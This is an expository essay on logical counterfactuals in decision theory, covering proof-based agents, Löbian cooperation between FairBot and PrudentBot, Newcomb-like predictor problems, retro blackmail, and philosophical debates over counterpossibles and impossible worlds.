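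In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the agent first looks for proofs that taking 5 yields 5 and that taking 10 yields 0. If PA proves that the agent doesn't take 10, the agent will record 5 for taking 5 and 0 for taking 10, and will take 5. So if it is provable that the agent doesn't take 10, then it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take 10, and the agent takes 5. The argument fails if the first outcome the agent checks for taking 10 is 10, because a proof that it doesn't take 10 would then lead it to record 10 for that action, which gives it no reason to avoid it.

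It follows that if the agent knows only the available actions and the possible utilities, the only search order that guarantees the best result in every such world starts with the highest possible utility for every action. If there is no highest utility, the agent can start with a symbol that counts as greater than any number. If it instead starts with a lower value for some action, a Löbian argument can rule out that action, whatever its true utility, when another action's true utility is high enough.

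Beginning with the highest utility amounts to playing chicken. If PA proved that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the highest utility for that action. It would then have to take the action, and PA would be wrong. This is why Benson-Tilsen describes playing chicken as the only way to win. The claim covers agents that choose by deduction alone and know the order of their own searches, so agents without this self-knowledge may not need to play chicken. Benson-Tilsen offers it as only "some small evidence" that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit what they can prove about themselves.

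### Oracles, chance and missing proofs

No computer can implement a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein thought this acceptable because the proposal was meant to define the best action rather than find it in practice. Slepnev's version without an oracle shows that the idea doesn't strictly require one, but that agent would still have to search an astronomical number of proofs.

Chance is a more serious limit, because if an outcome also depends on a coin toss, there may be no proof that an action leads to it. If the possible results are few and equally likely, the agent can treat each as a separate case. Slepnev does this for a driver who has to go straight on at one junction and turn off at the next, but can't tell them apart and sees a fresh coin toss at each. The agent looks for a policy that provably gets the driver home for all four possible pairs of tosses, then for three, and so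 on. The best it can do is one pair in four, by going straight on after one result and turning off after the other.

An agent with less tidy uncertainty would have to calculate expected utility conditional on A() = a, which again raises the problem of conditioning on something with probability zero. The obvious counterpart of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that, in the best-developed framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule might only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

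The proofs may not exist even in a deterministic world. Slepnev's oracle agent gives up if there is any action whose payoff Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove. A commenter suggested counting such payoffs as zero. Slepnev agreed that the modified agent would run, but didn't want to call its choices optimal, since such worlds often arise in games between players in different positions. If the other players also search for proofs, their actions depend on what PA can prove, and PA may be too weak to settle that. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) showed that some of these agents can still prove enough about each other to cooperate. However, an agent powerful enough to simulate its own predictor can do worse than a weaker one.

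## Predictors and opponents that reason about the agent's code (2010–2014)

A predictor who can read an agent's code can try to prove what the agent will do without running the code. Barasz and colleagues studied players of this kind in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where each program reads the other's source code before it moves. The payoffs are the same as in the twin dilemma, from 3 for defecting against a cooperator down to 0 for cooperating with a defector.

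Two economists, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee, had independently found a program that does well in this game. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It can't be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it also defects against any program that differs from it by even a single character. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter version of the same work, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out that Howard's and McAfee's programs would have defected against each other, because Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his in the language of recursion theory. A list of approved programs would help only with opponents the programmer had thought of. A program could instead simulate its opponent, which seems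 more flexible, but if both programs start by simulating each other, neither ever finishes.

### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

FairBot instead searches for a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot.

It's less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Mutual cooperation seems consistent, but so does mutual defection, where each program defects because it has no proof that the other cooperates. Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

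1. The second program cooperates if A is provable, so PA proves "if A is provable, then B". In the same way, PA proves "if B is provable, then A".
2. Suppose that "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, B and A are both true. PA can reproduce this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

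In the five-and-ten problem, the same theorem led an agent to take the smaller sum. Here it helps because a proof of cooperation leads the programs to cooperate. The corresponding argument for defection fails because PA cannot prove that the programs defect if mutual defection is provable. They defect only if there is no proof of cooperation, and a proof of defection rules out a proof of cooperation only if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

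Two FairBots also form an equilibrium, meaning neither player could gain by submitting a different program. A replacement that defects against FairBot gets 1, because FairBot also defects, and one that cooperates gets at most 2. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses this pair, with the same argument from Löb's theorem, to illustrate an equilibrium between programs.

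The argument depends only on what the two programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate. They can also use different formal theories. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent will cooperate with one using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, since both theories contain everything the argument requires.

FairBot as defined needs an oracle for provability, but a version that checks only proofs up to some length N also cooperates with itself if N is large enough. This result relies on a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019) proved a general theorem of this kind and applied it to programs that read each other's code.

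### PrudentBot and the test against a third program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. This earns it a payoff of 2, when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues think the intuition that FairBot should reward an opponent that trusts it comes from picturing the opponent as a person. They give the example of someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect others. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, with a small chance of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting her friends, which few people would feel they owed to a virus.

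PrudentBot avoids this mistake. It cooperates only if the opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. The second test needs this axiom to confirm that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because PA cannot prove that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so showing that PA has no such proof requires assuming that PA is consistent. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

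These are the payoffs to the program named at the start of each row:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Its own rewritten copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent can't provably cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot without considering a third program. A modal agent's actions depend only on what is provable about how the opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler modal agents. If a modal agent considers no third program and provably cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates too, so the agent can't distinguish them and must cooperate with both.

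PrudentBot can be called the best program for this game only with heavy qualification, because no program does best against every opponent. Someone can always write an opponent that defects against a given program and cooperates with all others. The same problem arises among modal agents. If two modal agents behave differently towards some modal agent, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. One example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubted that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they had no formal criterion for excluding such programs.

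Their theorems show that cooperation doesn't require identical code or an agreement in advance. They assume that each program sees the other's true source code, that PA is sound, and that the programs have an oracle or enough time for a very long search. Both papers answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will therefore cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. They present the results as evidence that a better decision theory is possible, but don't claim that it is practical.

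The results don't provide a method for evaluating logical counterfactuals either. Barasz and colleagues introduce provability logic as a framework for questions like "what would they do if I did this", but FairBot doesn't evaluate what would happen if it defected, and it doesn't use the payoffs. Its designers compared the payoffs when they chose its rule, but FairBot would follow the same rule in a game where mutual cooperation was the worst outcome.

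PrudentBot's second test comes closer, since it checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a program that always defects. But the opponent may treat DefectBot differently from how it would treat PrudentBot if PrudentBot defected. For example, an opponent that cooperates with every program except an exact copy of DefectBot passes both tests, so PrudentBot cooperates with it and gets 2. A defecting program other than DefectBot would get 3.

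### The agent that simulates its predictor

In April 2010, Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which having more computing power hurts the agent. Slepnev posted it on LessWrong in May 2011. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The predictor can read the agent's code but is far too slow to run it. The agent is fast enough to run the predictor's whole calculation, and does so to find out whether box B is full. Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating anything, because she can see that the agent will calculate her prediction and then respond to it. She leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't calculate the prediction might have taken only box B and received $1,000,000.

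*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* makes this precise by giving one party more computing power and the other stronger axioms. The first party reasons in PA and the second in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The agent is the proof-based UDT agent that searches from the best outcome down, starting here with $1,001,000.

In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor can search through every proof in PA, while the agent searches only ZFC proofs up to some length N. The agent can't simulate her, but it can trust her:

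1. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA is sound. ZFC can prove this.
2. If the agent takes one box, PA can prove it, because the agent's run is finite. ZFC can prove this too.
3. So ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills box B if and only if the agent takes one box.
4. The agent finds no proof that any action yields $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box.

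The agent fails when the two swap abilities, so that the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to length N and the agent searches every proof in PA. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can prove how it ends. If she fills box B, PA proves that she does and that taking both boxes therefore yields $1,001,000, so the agent takes both. If she predicts two-boxing and leaves box B empty, PA proves that too. The best the agent can then prove is that taking both boxes yields $1,000, so it again takes both. ZFC has short proofs of both halves of this argument, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes, and she leaves box B empty.

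*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* uses an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor to get the same results without the arbitrary limit N. The agent and the predictor both have oracles, and whichever has the weaker axioms has the more powerful oracle. The agent takes one box if it has the stronger axioms and two if it has the more powerful oracle.

According to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, two-boxing may even be right in the second version. The agent reasons in PA, which can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent can't establish that the predictor is reliable. That is a fair defence, but the same comment also points out that, oddly, PA proves that one-boxing yields nothing and doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If the agent were merely deriving nonsense from a false premise, we might expect it to prove both. Instead, the agent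 treats the empty box as a settled fact, although the box is empty only because of how the agent reasons.

### Ten dollars and a perfect predictor

Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar game by Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, but the human can't simulate the agent.

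The human doesn't know much about UDT but has heard that it predicts people very well. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any higher number would get it nothing. So she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. (Writing 10 would be riskier for her. The agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, and would have no reason to write 0.)

Slepnev called this the "stupid winner paradox". Two superintelligent players could presumably agree on $5 each, while a human facing one of them can demand $9. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent gives her something like a first mover's advantage.

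One reader compared the human to a rock with "9" written on it. A good player would unsurprisingly accept $1 from a rock, because the player has no way to get more. But the comparison leaves out that she wrote 9 because she expected this opponent to give way, whereas a rock would show 9 to any opponent. If she had expected the opponent to write 5 whatever she did, her best choice would have been 5 too.

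A commenter on Soares and Fallenstein's paper argued that a UDT agent should be able to see the advantage of not giving way. But the agent would benefit only if it still wrote 5 after calculating that the human had written 9, turning down the dollar, and if the human knew it would do this. The human in the story has only heard that UDT is good at prediction, so she would probably write 9 anyway, and both would get nothing.

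### Which decision comes first

In an ordinary game, the order of moves tells each player what to hold fixed. If the human writes her number first and shows it to the agent, the agent should take it as given. Here nobody sees the other's move, and both moves are the results of fixed computations. Each party can still work out something about the other, and the result depends on whose decision stays fixed while the other adjusts to it:

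| Held fixed | Adjusts | Newcomb's problem | Sum-to-ten game |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision | The other party's | One box, $1,000,000 | Agent gets $9, human gets $1 |
| The other party's decision | The agent's | Two boxes, $1,000 | Agent gets $1, human gets $9 |

The agent would prefer the first row in both games. In 2009, when Dai described the game with a submitted program, Yudkowsky had encountered the question of who moves first but not answered it.

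A TDT-style graph doesn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky drew an arrow from the agent's computation to an imperfect predictor's. But an agent that simulates the predictor also uses her result in its own calculation, so there should be a second arrow from her computation to the agent's. The two arrows form a loop, which Pearl's graphs don't allow. Someone has to delete one of them, and the dispute is over which one. Soares and Fallenstein thought it would be hard in general to say how supposing a different output for one algorithm affects other algorithms that rely on an imperfect model of it.

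Proof search gives an answer, but for the wrong sort of reason. In the two formal versions of Newcomb's problem, swapping the axioms and computing power of the agent and the predictor is enough to change the agent's choice. The agent holds the prediction fixed if its theory can prove what the prediction is. Whether it can prove this depends on the relative strength of the two searches, and it is hard to see why that should determine which party ought to adjust to the other.

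Choosing a whole policy in advance, as in UDT1.1, doesn't help when the agent has calculated the prediction, because UDT only sets aside what the agent observes. In counterfactual mugging, the agent pays even though it can see that it has lost the toss. Someone on LessWrong asked why UDT wouldn't likewise take one box after calculating that it was empty. The answer was that the existing formal agents would never find a proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to expect one-boxing, because an agent searching for such a proof doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power.

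### Attempts to stop the agent from calculating too much

A commenter proposed solving the problem by having the agent not simulate the predictor. Slepnev replied that he wanted a general theory that would get this case right automatically, and that existing versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking".

Another commenter suggested letting the agent reason about the length of its own proofs. The agent might prove that relying on any proof longer than some limit would get it only $1,000, and then choose a shorter argument for one-boxing. Someone replied that the agent could already prove this but couldn't act on it. To do so, it would have to ignore a valid proof because of a second proof about what happens to agents that use the first, and the decision rule had no step for this. Slepnev said he would like a theory that had one.

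In March 2012, Nesov proposed a more developed approach, which he called the diagonal method. It resembles playing chicken. For a limited number of steps, the agent acts to prevent any short proof from establishing the prediction outright. If it then finds an early proof that its taking one box implies that the predictor will expect one-boxing, it acts on that proof at once, before doing enough work to simulate the predictor. A weak predictor might be able to follow such a short deliberation and fill the box. The number of steps must be very small compared with what the agent could do, which brings back the kind of arbitrary limit that Slepnev had wanted to remove from proof-based agents.

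After the work on FairBot, a commenter proposed changing the predictor. It would look only for a proof that the agent takes one box, filling box B if it found one and leaving the box empty otherwise. This is FairBot's rule, and it settles what the predictor does when it can't prove anything, which the original problem had left unclear. The reply was that the UDT agent would still take both boxes. To cooperate as two FairBots do, the agent would have to limit itself to the same one-sided search. A UDT agent looks for the best outcome it can prove, so once it has a proof that the other side cooperates, it also checks whether it could gain by defecting, which FairBot never does.

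Participants in the discussion also disagreed about whether the agent had made a mistake. One argued that the predictor's decision doesn't depend on the agent's, so the agent faces a predictor who was always going to expect two-boxing and does as well as it can. Drescher accepted that there was no dependence in UDT's sense. He thought the question was whether that was the right sense for making decisions, which UDT's own verdict could hardly settle. Slepnev sided with Drescher, because a human could win in this situation and UDT couldn't.

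If both players in the sum-to-ten game try to make sure that their own decision comes first, both will write 9 and get nothing. This difficulty doesn't arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual cooperation is the natural outcome for two similar programs to aim at. Barasz and colleagues observe that in other games, the counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot would turn the problem into one of coordination or bargaining without showing how to resolve it. They list this as an open problem, along with the case of three agents who can read each other's code and must agree on how to divide a prize.

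Slepnev listed the simulated predictor and the stupid winner among the open problems of decision theory. Thirteen years later, a contributor returned to the thread and reported that both were still open. The contributor argued that the predictor in the first problem can expect two-boxing, and the human in the second can demand $9, because each knows that the agent will update on whatever it calculates about them. The remedy seemed to be an agent that is updateless about logical facts as well as observations, but nobody knew how to build one without creating other problems.

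## Logical counterfactuals as a stated open problem (2014–2015)

Until 2014, most discussion of these puzzles took place on LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein then presented logical counterfactuals as an open problem for artificial intelligence researchers in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a MIRI technical report, and in a shorter paper for a conference in Berlin in July 2015.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to define good decisions with a precise procedure that would take a description of an environment and an agent inside it, and return the best action available to that agent. They did not think testing could replace such a definition. Their example was an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit. The algorithm would have evolved an oscillator in a simulation, but on real hardware it turned the tracks on its motherboard into a makeshift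 radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. A more powerful system could also meet situations that its programmers had neither tested nor imagined, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theoretical reason to expect good decisions there.

The obvious procedure is to list the agent's actions, calculate the expected utility of each, and return the one with the highest. Soares and Fallenstein assumed the list was given, though they thought it could be hard to produce when the boundary between agent and environment is unclear. The calculation requires knowing what would happen if a deterministic agent did something it will not do. They wrote that no satisfactory theory of such counterfactuals existed yet.

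### Why a causal agent would not repair its own rule

One might think that programmers could leave this problem to the machine. An intelligent agent that could rewrite its own code would presumably notice when its decision rule was costing it money, and adopt a better one. Soares and Fallenstein answered with a CDT agent that will play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Events happen in this order:

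1. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. Each copy has a chance to rewrite itself.
4. The copies play each other.

Before the agent is copied, CDT recommends that it modify itself to stop following CDT. The copy will inherit any change the agent makes to its own code, so the change causally affects both players. The agent will get 2 if it makes itself cooperate with its copy and 1 if it leaves its code alone.

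Suppose it misses this chance. After the copying, neither copy can causally affect the other, so CDT recommends defecting, as in the twin dilemma. Each copy keeps CDT and gets 1.

The agent wants the same things before and after the copying and maximizes expected utility both times, but it holds different things fixed when it imagines acting differently. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of an agent's preferences and its method of constructing counterfactuals its "optimization target". A CDT agent's target changes over time. At any time t, CDT itself recommends that the agent prevent this by rewriting itself to always do what would have been best according to the causal counterfactuals it constructs at t.

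An agent that did this would do well in every Newcomb-like problem that began after t. It would one-box, for example, if the predictor examined it the next day. But it would still two-box if the predictor had examined it the day before t. Soares and Fallenstein argued that this failure matters even after t, because anyone who has the agent's original source code can put it in a problem that began in its past.

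### Retro blackmail

Their example builds on a simpler case of blackmail. A wealthy artificial agent trades on the stock market. An honest researcher, who can perfectly predict an agent from its source code, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the agent at least $150 million each. If she deploys it, it will lie dormant for a day, and the agent can stop it by sending her $100 million. She is very risk-averse and will deploy the virus only if she is confident the agent will pay.

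Once she has deployed the virus, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. She deploys it because she foresees this, and she would have left alone an agent that was sure to refuse. If the agent sees the danger before she obtains its code, CDT recommends a patch that makes it refuse, because the patch will change the code she reads.

In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent then has a chance to patch itself before she decides whether to deploy the virus. She knows about this chance and allows for it in her prediction. These are the possible losses:

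| | She expects payment and deploys the virus | She expects refusal and does not deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves itself unpatched | $100 million | Nothing |
| The agent patches itself to refuse | $150 million | Nothing |

A CDT agent treats her prediction as independent of what it does now. If q is the probability that she deploys the virus, the agent expects to lose 100q million dollars without the patch and 150q million with it, so it doesn't patch itself. If it were certain that she would deploy the virus, it would even pay $49 million to stop someone else from installing the patch, since losing $149 million in total is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can work out from the original code that the agent won't patch itself, so she deploys the virus and collects the money.

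Under LDT, the agent notices that she is predicting whether its original code would install a patch if given the chance, and that it is now running that same computation. If the result is "install", she expects a refusal and doesn't deploy the virus. If the result is "don't install", she expects payment and deploys it. The agent loses nothing if it installs the patch and $100 million if it doesn't, so it installs the patch. Installing would still be better if she misjudged one agent in ten of each kind, because agents that refuse would lose $15 million on average and agents that pay would lose $90 million.

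Making the decision earlier would not help a CDT agent. Its original code was already fixed when it could first act, and nothing it does afterwards can causally affect a simulation of that code. Choosing a whole policy by its causal effects is not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that does this refuses to pay in the simpler case but still pays in retro blackmail. A proof-based UDT agent refuses in both, because it can prove that refusing leads to no loss.

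A causal decision theorist could accept all of this and still deny that the agent makes a mistake. By the time the agent acts, it can no longer influence its original code, and once the virus is in place, it loses less by paying. But a programmer who follows CDT would still write an agent that refuses, if she finishes before the researcher gets the code. So even CDT gives programmers a reason not to build a CDT agent and rely on it to improve itself. That doesn't mean they should build one that uses logical counterfactuals. If they can foresee a particular threat, they could write "refuse" into the code, so the case for a general rule depends on threats that nobody has foreseen.

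### Drawing a graph of logical dependence

Soares and Fallenstein considered whether surgery on a graph, as in TDT, could supply the rule. CDT already has some trouble with its graphs, because they need a single node for the agent's act, but a sufficiently detailed description of a computer contains only transistors. Treating the act as one node discards details that may matter. For example, an agent might overheat if it chose an action that required a lot of computation.

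For LDT, the graph must also have a node for the agent's algorithm, connected to every place where the algorithm affects the world. Building the graph therefore requires a way to recognise the algorithm in a description of physical objects. The agent's twin might run a program written in a different language, or its programmer might have disguised the code. No general method can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always give the same output, so any method of finding copies will miss some. FairBot can recognise cooperation across programming languages, but it works only in a restricted game and searches for proofs instead of using a graph.

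Finding exact copies would not be enough. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who does what the agent does 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph they want has arrows from the agent's algorithm to both players' acts and from a source of randomness to the opponent's act. With their payoffs, cooperating has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better only if the opponent matches the agent more than 75 percent of the time, so an agent that slightly underestimated the strength of the connection would defect.

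The other obstacle is working out what else changes when surgery changes the output of the agent's algorithm. This is clear when an opponent's program refers to the agent's and copies its output 80 percent of the time, but much less clear when the program correlates with the agent's without mentioning it, or acts on an imperfect model of the agent. Two programs written independently might agree 80 percent of the time just because both usually find the right answer. An agent can't tell from the rate of agreement alone whether the other program's output would change along with its own. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that they needed a better notion of how "changing" one logical fact can "affect" another.

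Soares and Fallenstein admitted that this question might not be meaningful, and that a satisfactory way to reason about logical counterfactuals might not exist. They thought a theory of logical uncertainty might help, but no satisfactory theory of that existed either. If the problem proved too hard, programmers might instead have a machine work out which decision theory humans would have wanted after more thought. The programmers would first have to trust the machine to make that decision well. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that anyone understood decision theory well enough even to establish that trust.

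### When every counterpossible is true

Philosophers had been arguing for decades about counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals whose "if" part is impossible. Most of them start from the theory of counterfactuals that Stalnaker and Lewis developed. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with the sentence "If it hadn't snowed last night, then John's train wouldn't have been late." The sentence is true if John's train is on time in all the possible worlds without snow that are otherwise most similar to ours. When the "if" part is impossible, there are no such worlds, so the "then" part is trivially true in all of them, whatever it says, and every counterpossible is true on this theory.

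An agent can't make decisions with the standard theory. Suppose an agent in the twin dilemma knows that its algorithm returns "defect". Under the theory, the agent assigns probability 1 to the claim that the payoff would be 3 if the algorithm returned "cooperate". It also assigns probability 1 to the same claim with a payoff of 2, 1, or 0. CDT's formula therefore values cooperating at 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, twice the highest payoff in the game.

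The cryptography example shows how strange the result is outside decision theory. P versus NP was still unsolved on 28 November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about results too dangerous to publish and warned that a solution could put bank transactions and nuclear secrets at risk. The danger would come from finding that P equals NP. If P does not equal NP, then under the standard theory, both "if P equaled NP, the internet's cryptography would break" and "if P equaled NP, the internet's cryptography would not break" are true. People can evidently tell these claims apart without knowing whether P could equal NP.

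The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the standard theory in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*. His main argument starts from the idea that a counterfactual concerns only what would hold if its "if" part held. Its truth should therefore depend only on the possible worlds where the "if" part is true, and on which of those worlds also make the "then" part true. Since an impossible "if" part is true in no possible world, all counterpossibles must have the same truth value. "If A were true, A would be true" always holds, even for an impossible A, so all counterpossibles must be true.

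Lewis separately argued that if a contradiction were true, everything would be true. He reasoned that if a claim would be true on some supposition, so would its logical consequences, and everything follows from a contradiction. Berto and colleagues reject the step about logical consequences. They deny, for example, that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. In their view, a supposition can involve situations where a claim holds but some of its consequences don't.

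Williamson also appeals to proofs by contradiction. One such proof shows that there is no largest prime by starting from the supposition that p is the largest. No prime up to p divides p! + 1, where p! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p, so if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime. But p! + 1 is larger than p, so it would also be composite if p were the largest prime. Mathematicians accept both counterpossibles because they reason from the supposition while keeping the rest of arithmetic. Williamson argues that a theory on which counterpossibles can be false puts this reasoning in doubt, since arithmetic might not work as usual in an impossible situation.

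He thinks counterpossibles can still be informative on his view. Hearing that 2 + 2 would be 5 if Plato had been Socrates can teach you that Plato could not have been Socrates. He also explains why some true counterpossibles sound wrong. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor" is misleading in a discussion of English politics because it suggests a political connection, when the speaker could simply have said that nobody can square the circle.

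### Impossible worlds

The Hobbes example comes from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who in 1997 proposed extending the standard theory to impossible worlds. Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which mathematicians later proved impossible. It seems plainly false that sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if he had secretly succeeded, and true that they would not have.

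Berto and colleagues give a simple version of Nolan's approach. They add impossible worlds to the possible ones and assign truth values directly to the sentences in them, without requiring the values to obey logic. In an impossible world, "it is raining and it is not raining" can be true while "it is raining" is false. The model assigns each supposition a set of worlds, and a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all of them. The statement about the children is false because they remain indifferent in at least one of the worlds where Hobbes squares the circle.

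This change need not affect ordinary counterfactuals. Under Nolan's Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, every possible world is more similar to ours than any impossible world is. So when a supposition could be true, we consider only possible worlds, and the usual logic of counterfactuals still applies.

Williamson agrees that the statement about the children seems false, but he attributes this to a fallible habit of thought. To judge a counterfactual, we imagine its "if" part and ask whether we would accept the "then" part. When he imagines Hobbes doing geometry alone in his room, he concludes that the children would not care, and is then inclined to deny that they would. The habit usually works, but he thinks it misleads us about impossible suppositions. A similar habit misleads us about "Every unicorn is a fish", which sounds false but is true in standard modern logic because there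 are no unicorns. *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026) points out that the false judgements such a habit produces would feel just as intuitive as the true ones, so a philosophical theory that fitted all our intuitions would fit the errors too.

Berto and colleagues discuss a specific form of the habit, in which someone who accepts "if A, then B" automatically rejects "if A, then not B". This doesn't seem to match what people think. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" sounds true, and so does the same sentence with "it would not be raining". "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" sounds false, but so does the same sentence with "it would not be Tuesday". If we rejected counterpossibles only after accepting their opposites, we would have no reason to reject both. *Impossible worlds are here to stay*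 (2026) also responds to Williamson's objection to theories that state separately what makes a sentence true and what makes it false, arguing that truth conditions are enough.

For proofs by contradiction, Berto and colleagues appeal to context. Speakers always hold some facts fixed when they consider a counterfactual, and which facts they hold fixed depends on the conversation. In a proof about primes, everyone keeps the ordinary facts about addition and division, so both statements about p! + 1 are true. In a discussion of finitism, people might suppose that there is a greatest number, and they would then no longer hold fixed that every number has a successor.

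They apply the same idea to another of Nolan's examples. Someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer 11. If 5 + 7 were 13, you would still have been wrong. Williamson replied that there is an equally strong argument that you would have been right. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps give 0 = 1, so if you gave 0 right answers, you gave 1. Berto and colleagues deny that the arguments are equally strong. To conclude that you would have been wrong, we need to hold fixed only the question, your answer and the fact that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also needs the rules for subtracting one from both sides. Outside a mathematical proof, we would not normally keep those rules when supposing that 5 + 7 is 13, because that supposition already interferes with how numbers add up.

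This suggests that the trouble with proof-based agents may be that they reason as if they were always in the middle of a mathematical proof, with all of arithmetic held fixed. To avoid spurious proofs, such an agent would have to give up some of the facts that determine the algorithm's output and keep those that determine the payoff.

The dispute over the meaning of "if" may matter less to LDT than it seems. Even if Williamson is right that every counterpossible is true in English, an agent could still use a procedure that evaluates some suppositions differently from others, as people do when they think about Hobbes. If he is wrong, some counterpossibles are false, but the agent still needs a way to work out which ones.

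### Whether similarity could guide an agent

An agent could try to evaluate each possible output by consulting the most similar worlds, possible or not, where its algorithm returns that output. It needs at least one such world for every output, and impossible worlds make this easy. But they also include worlds where the output leads to any payoff at all. Suppose that an algorithm A in fact returns "defect" in the twin dilemma, so both copies defect and each gets 1. Here are four worlds where A returns "cooperate":

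| What changes along with A's output | The agent | Its twin | The agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies' acts | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2 |
| Only the agent's act | Cooperates | Defects | 0 |
| Neither copy's act | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Both copies' acts and the rules of the game | Cooperates | Cooperates | 1,000,000 |

LDT gives the intended answer only if the world with a payoff of 2 is the most similar to ours. The world with a payoff of 0 corresponds to CDT. If similarity means changing as little as possible, the most similar world seems to be the one where neither copy's act changes, since it differs from ours only in one fact about A.

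Few philosophers have said in detail how to measure similarity between impossible worlds, but Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno did in 2013. As Williamson describes their proposal, the more similar of two impossible worlds is the one with fewer sentences that contradict the background facts held fixed in the context. Ties go to the world that preserves more of the relevant implications a speaker could work out by reasoning alone. If the background facts include how both copies act, the most similar world is the one where neither act changes. If they include only the copies' code and the rules of the game, the first three worlds can tie on contradictions. The first is then the most similar because it preserves the implication from "the twin runs A, and A returns 'cooperate'" to "the twin cooperates". So the measure can give LDT's answer, but only after someone has chosen the right background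 facts, which is much the same task as deciding which arrows to draw in a logical graph.

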